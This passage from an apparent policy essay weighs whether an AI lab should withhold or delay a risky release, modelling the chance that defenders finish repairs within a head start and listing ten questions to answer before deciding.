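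Commey is more cautious about such head starts, which help only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need three months on average to finish repairs, and attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, as Commey assumes. If repairs and substitutes both arrive at random at steady rates, as in Commey's model, a nine-week head start gives a typical defender a 46% chance of finishing in time, and a full year gives an 80% chance. Anthropic's partners had longer than nine weeks in practice, because Fable 5 passed its riskiest questions to a weaker model. Still, a lab planning a head start should first ask defenders how long their repairs take.

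### Questions to answer before deciding

1. Leaving norms aside, which option is best, and by how much?
2. Which options lie between full release and silence, and who loses what under each?
3. Which norm is the decision meant to support, and what would that norm cost when labs apply it to harmless work?
4. Who might decide differently later because of this choice, and how will they learn about it and the reasons for it?
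5. By how many percentage points would the norm's chance have to rise to repay the sacrifice, and has any single decision in the field plausibly done that much?
6. Would publishing the reasons, or agreeing with one other lab beforehand, have most of the same effect?
7. What will other labs conclude if they think the motive is commercial, or if someone rebuilds the withheld part within two months?
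8. Who else could release the same thing, and if they have held back, is it because of danger, profit or lack of interest?
9. What could nobody take back afterwards, and who will use the delay to find out whether the danger is real?
10. Is the lab willing to say publicly that setting an example is one of its reasons?
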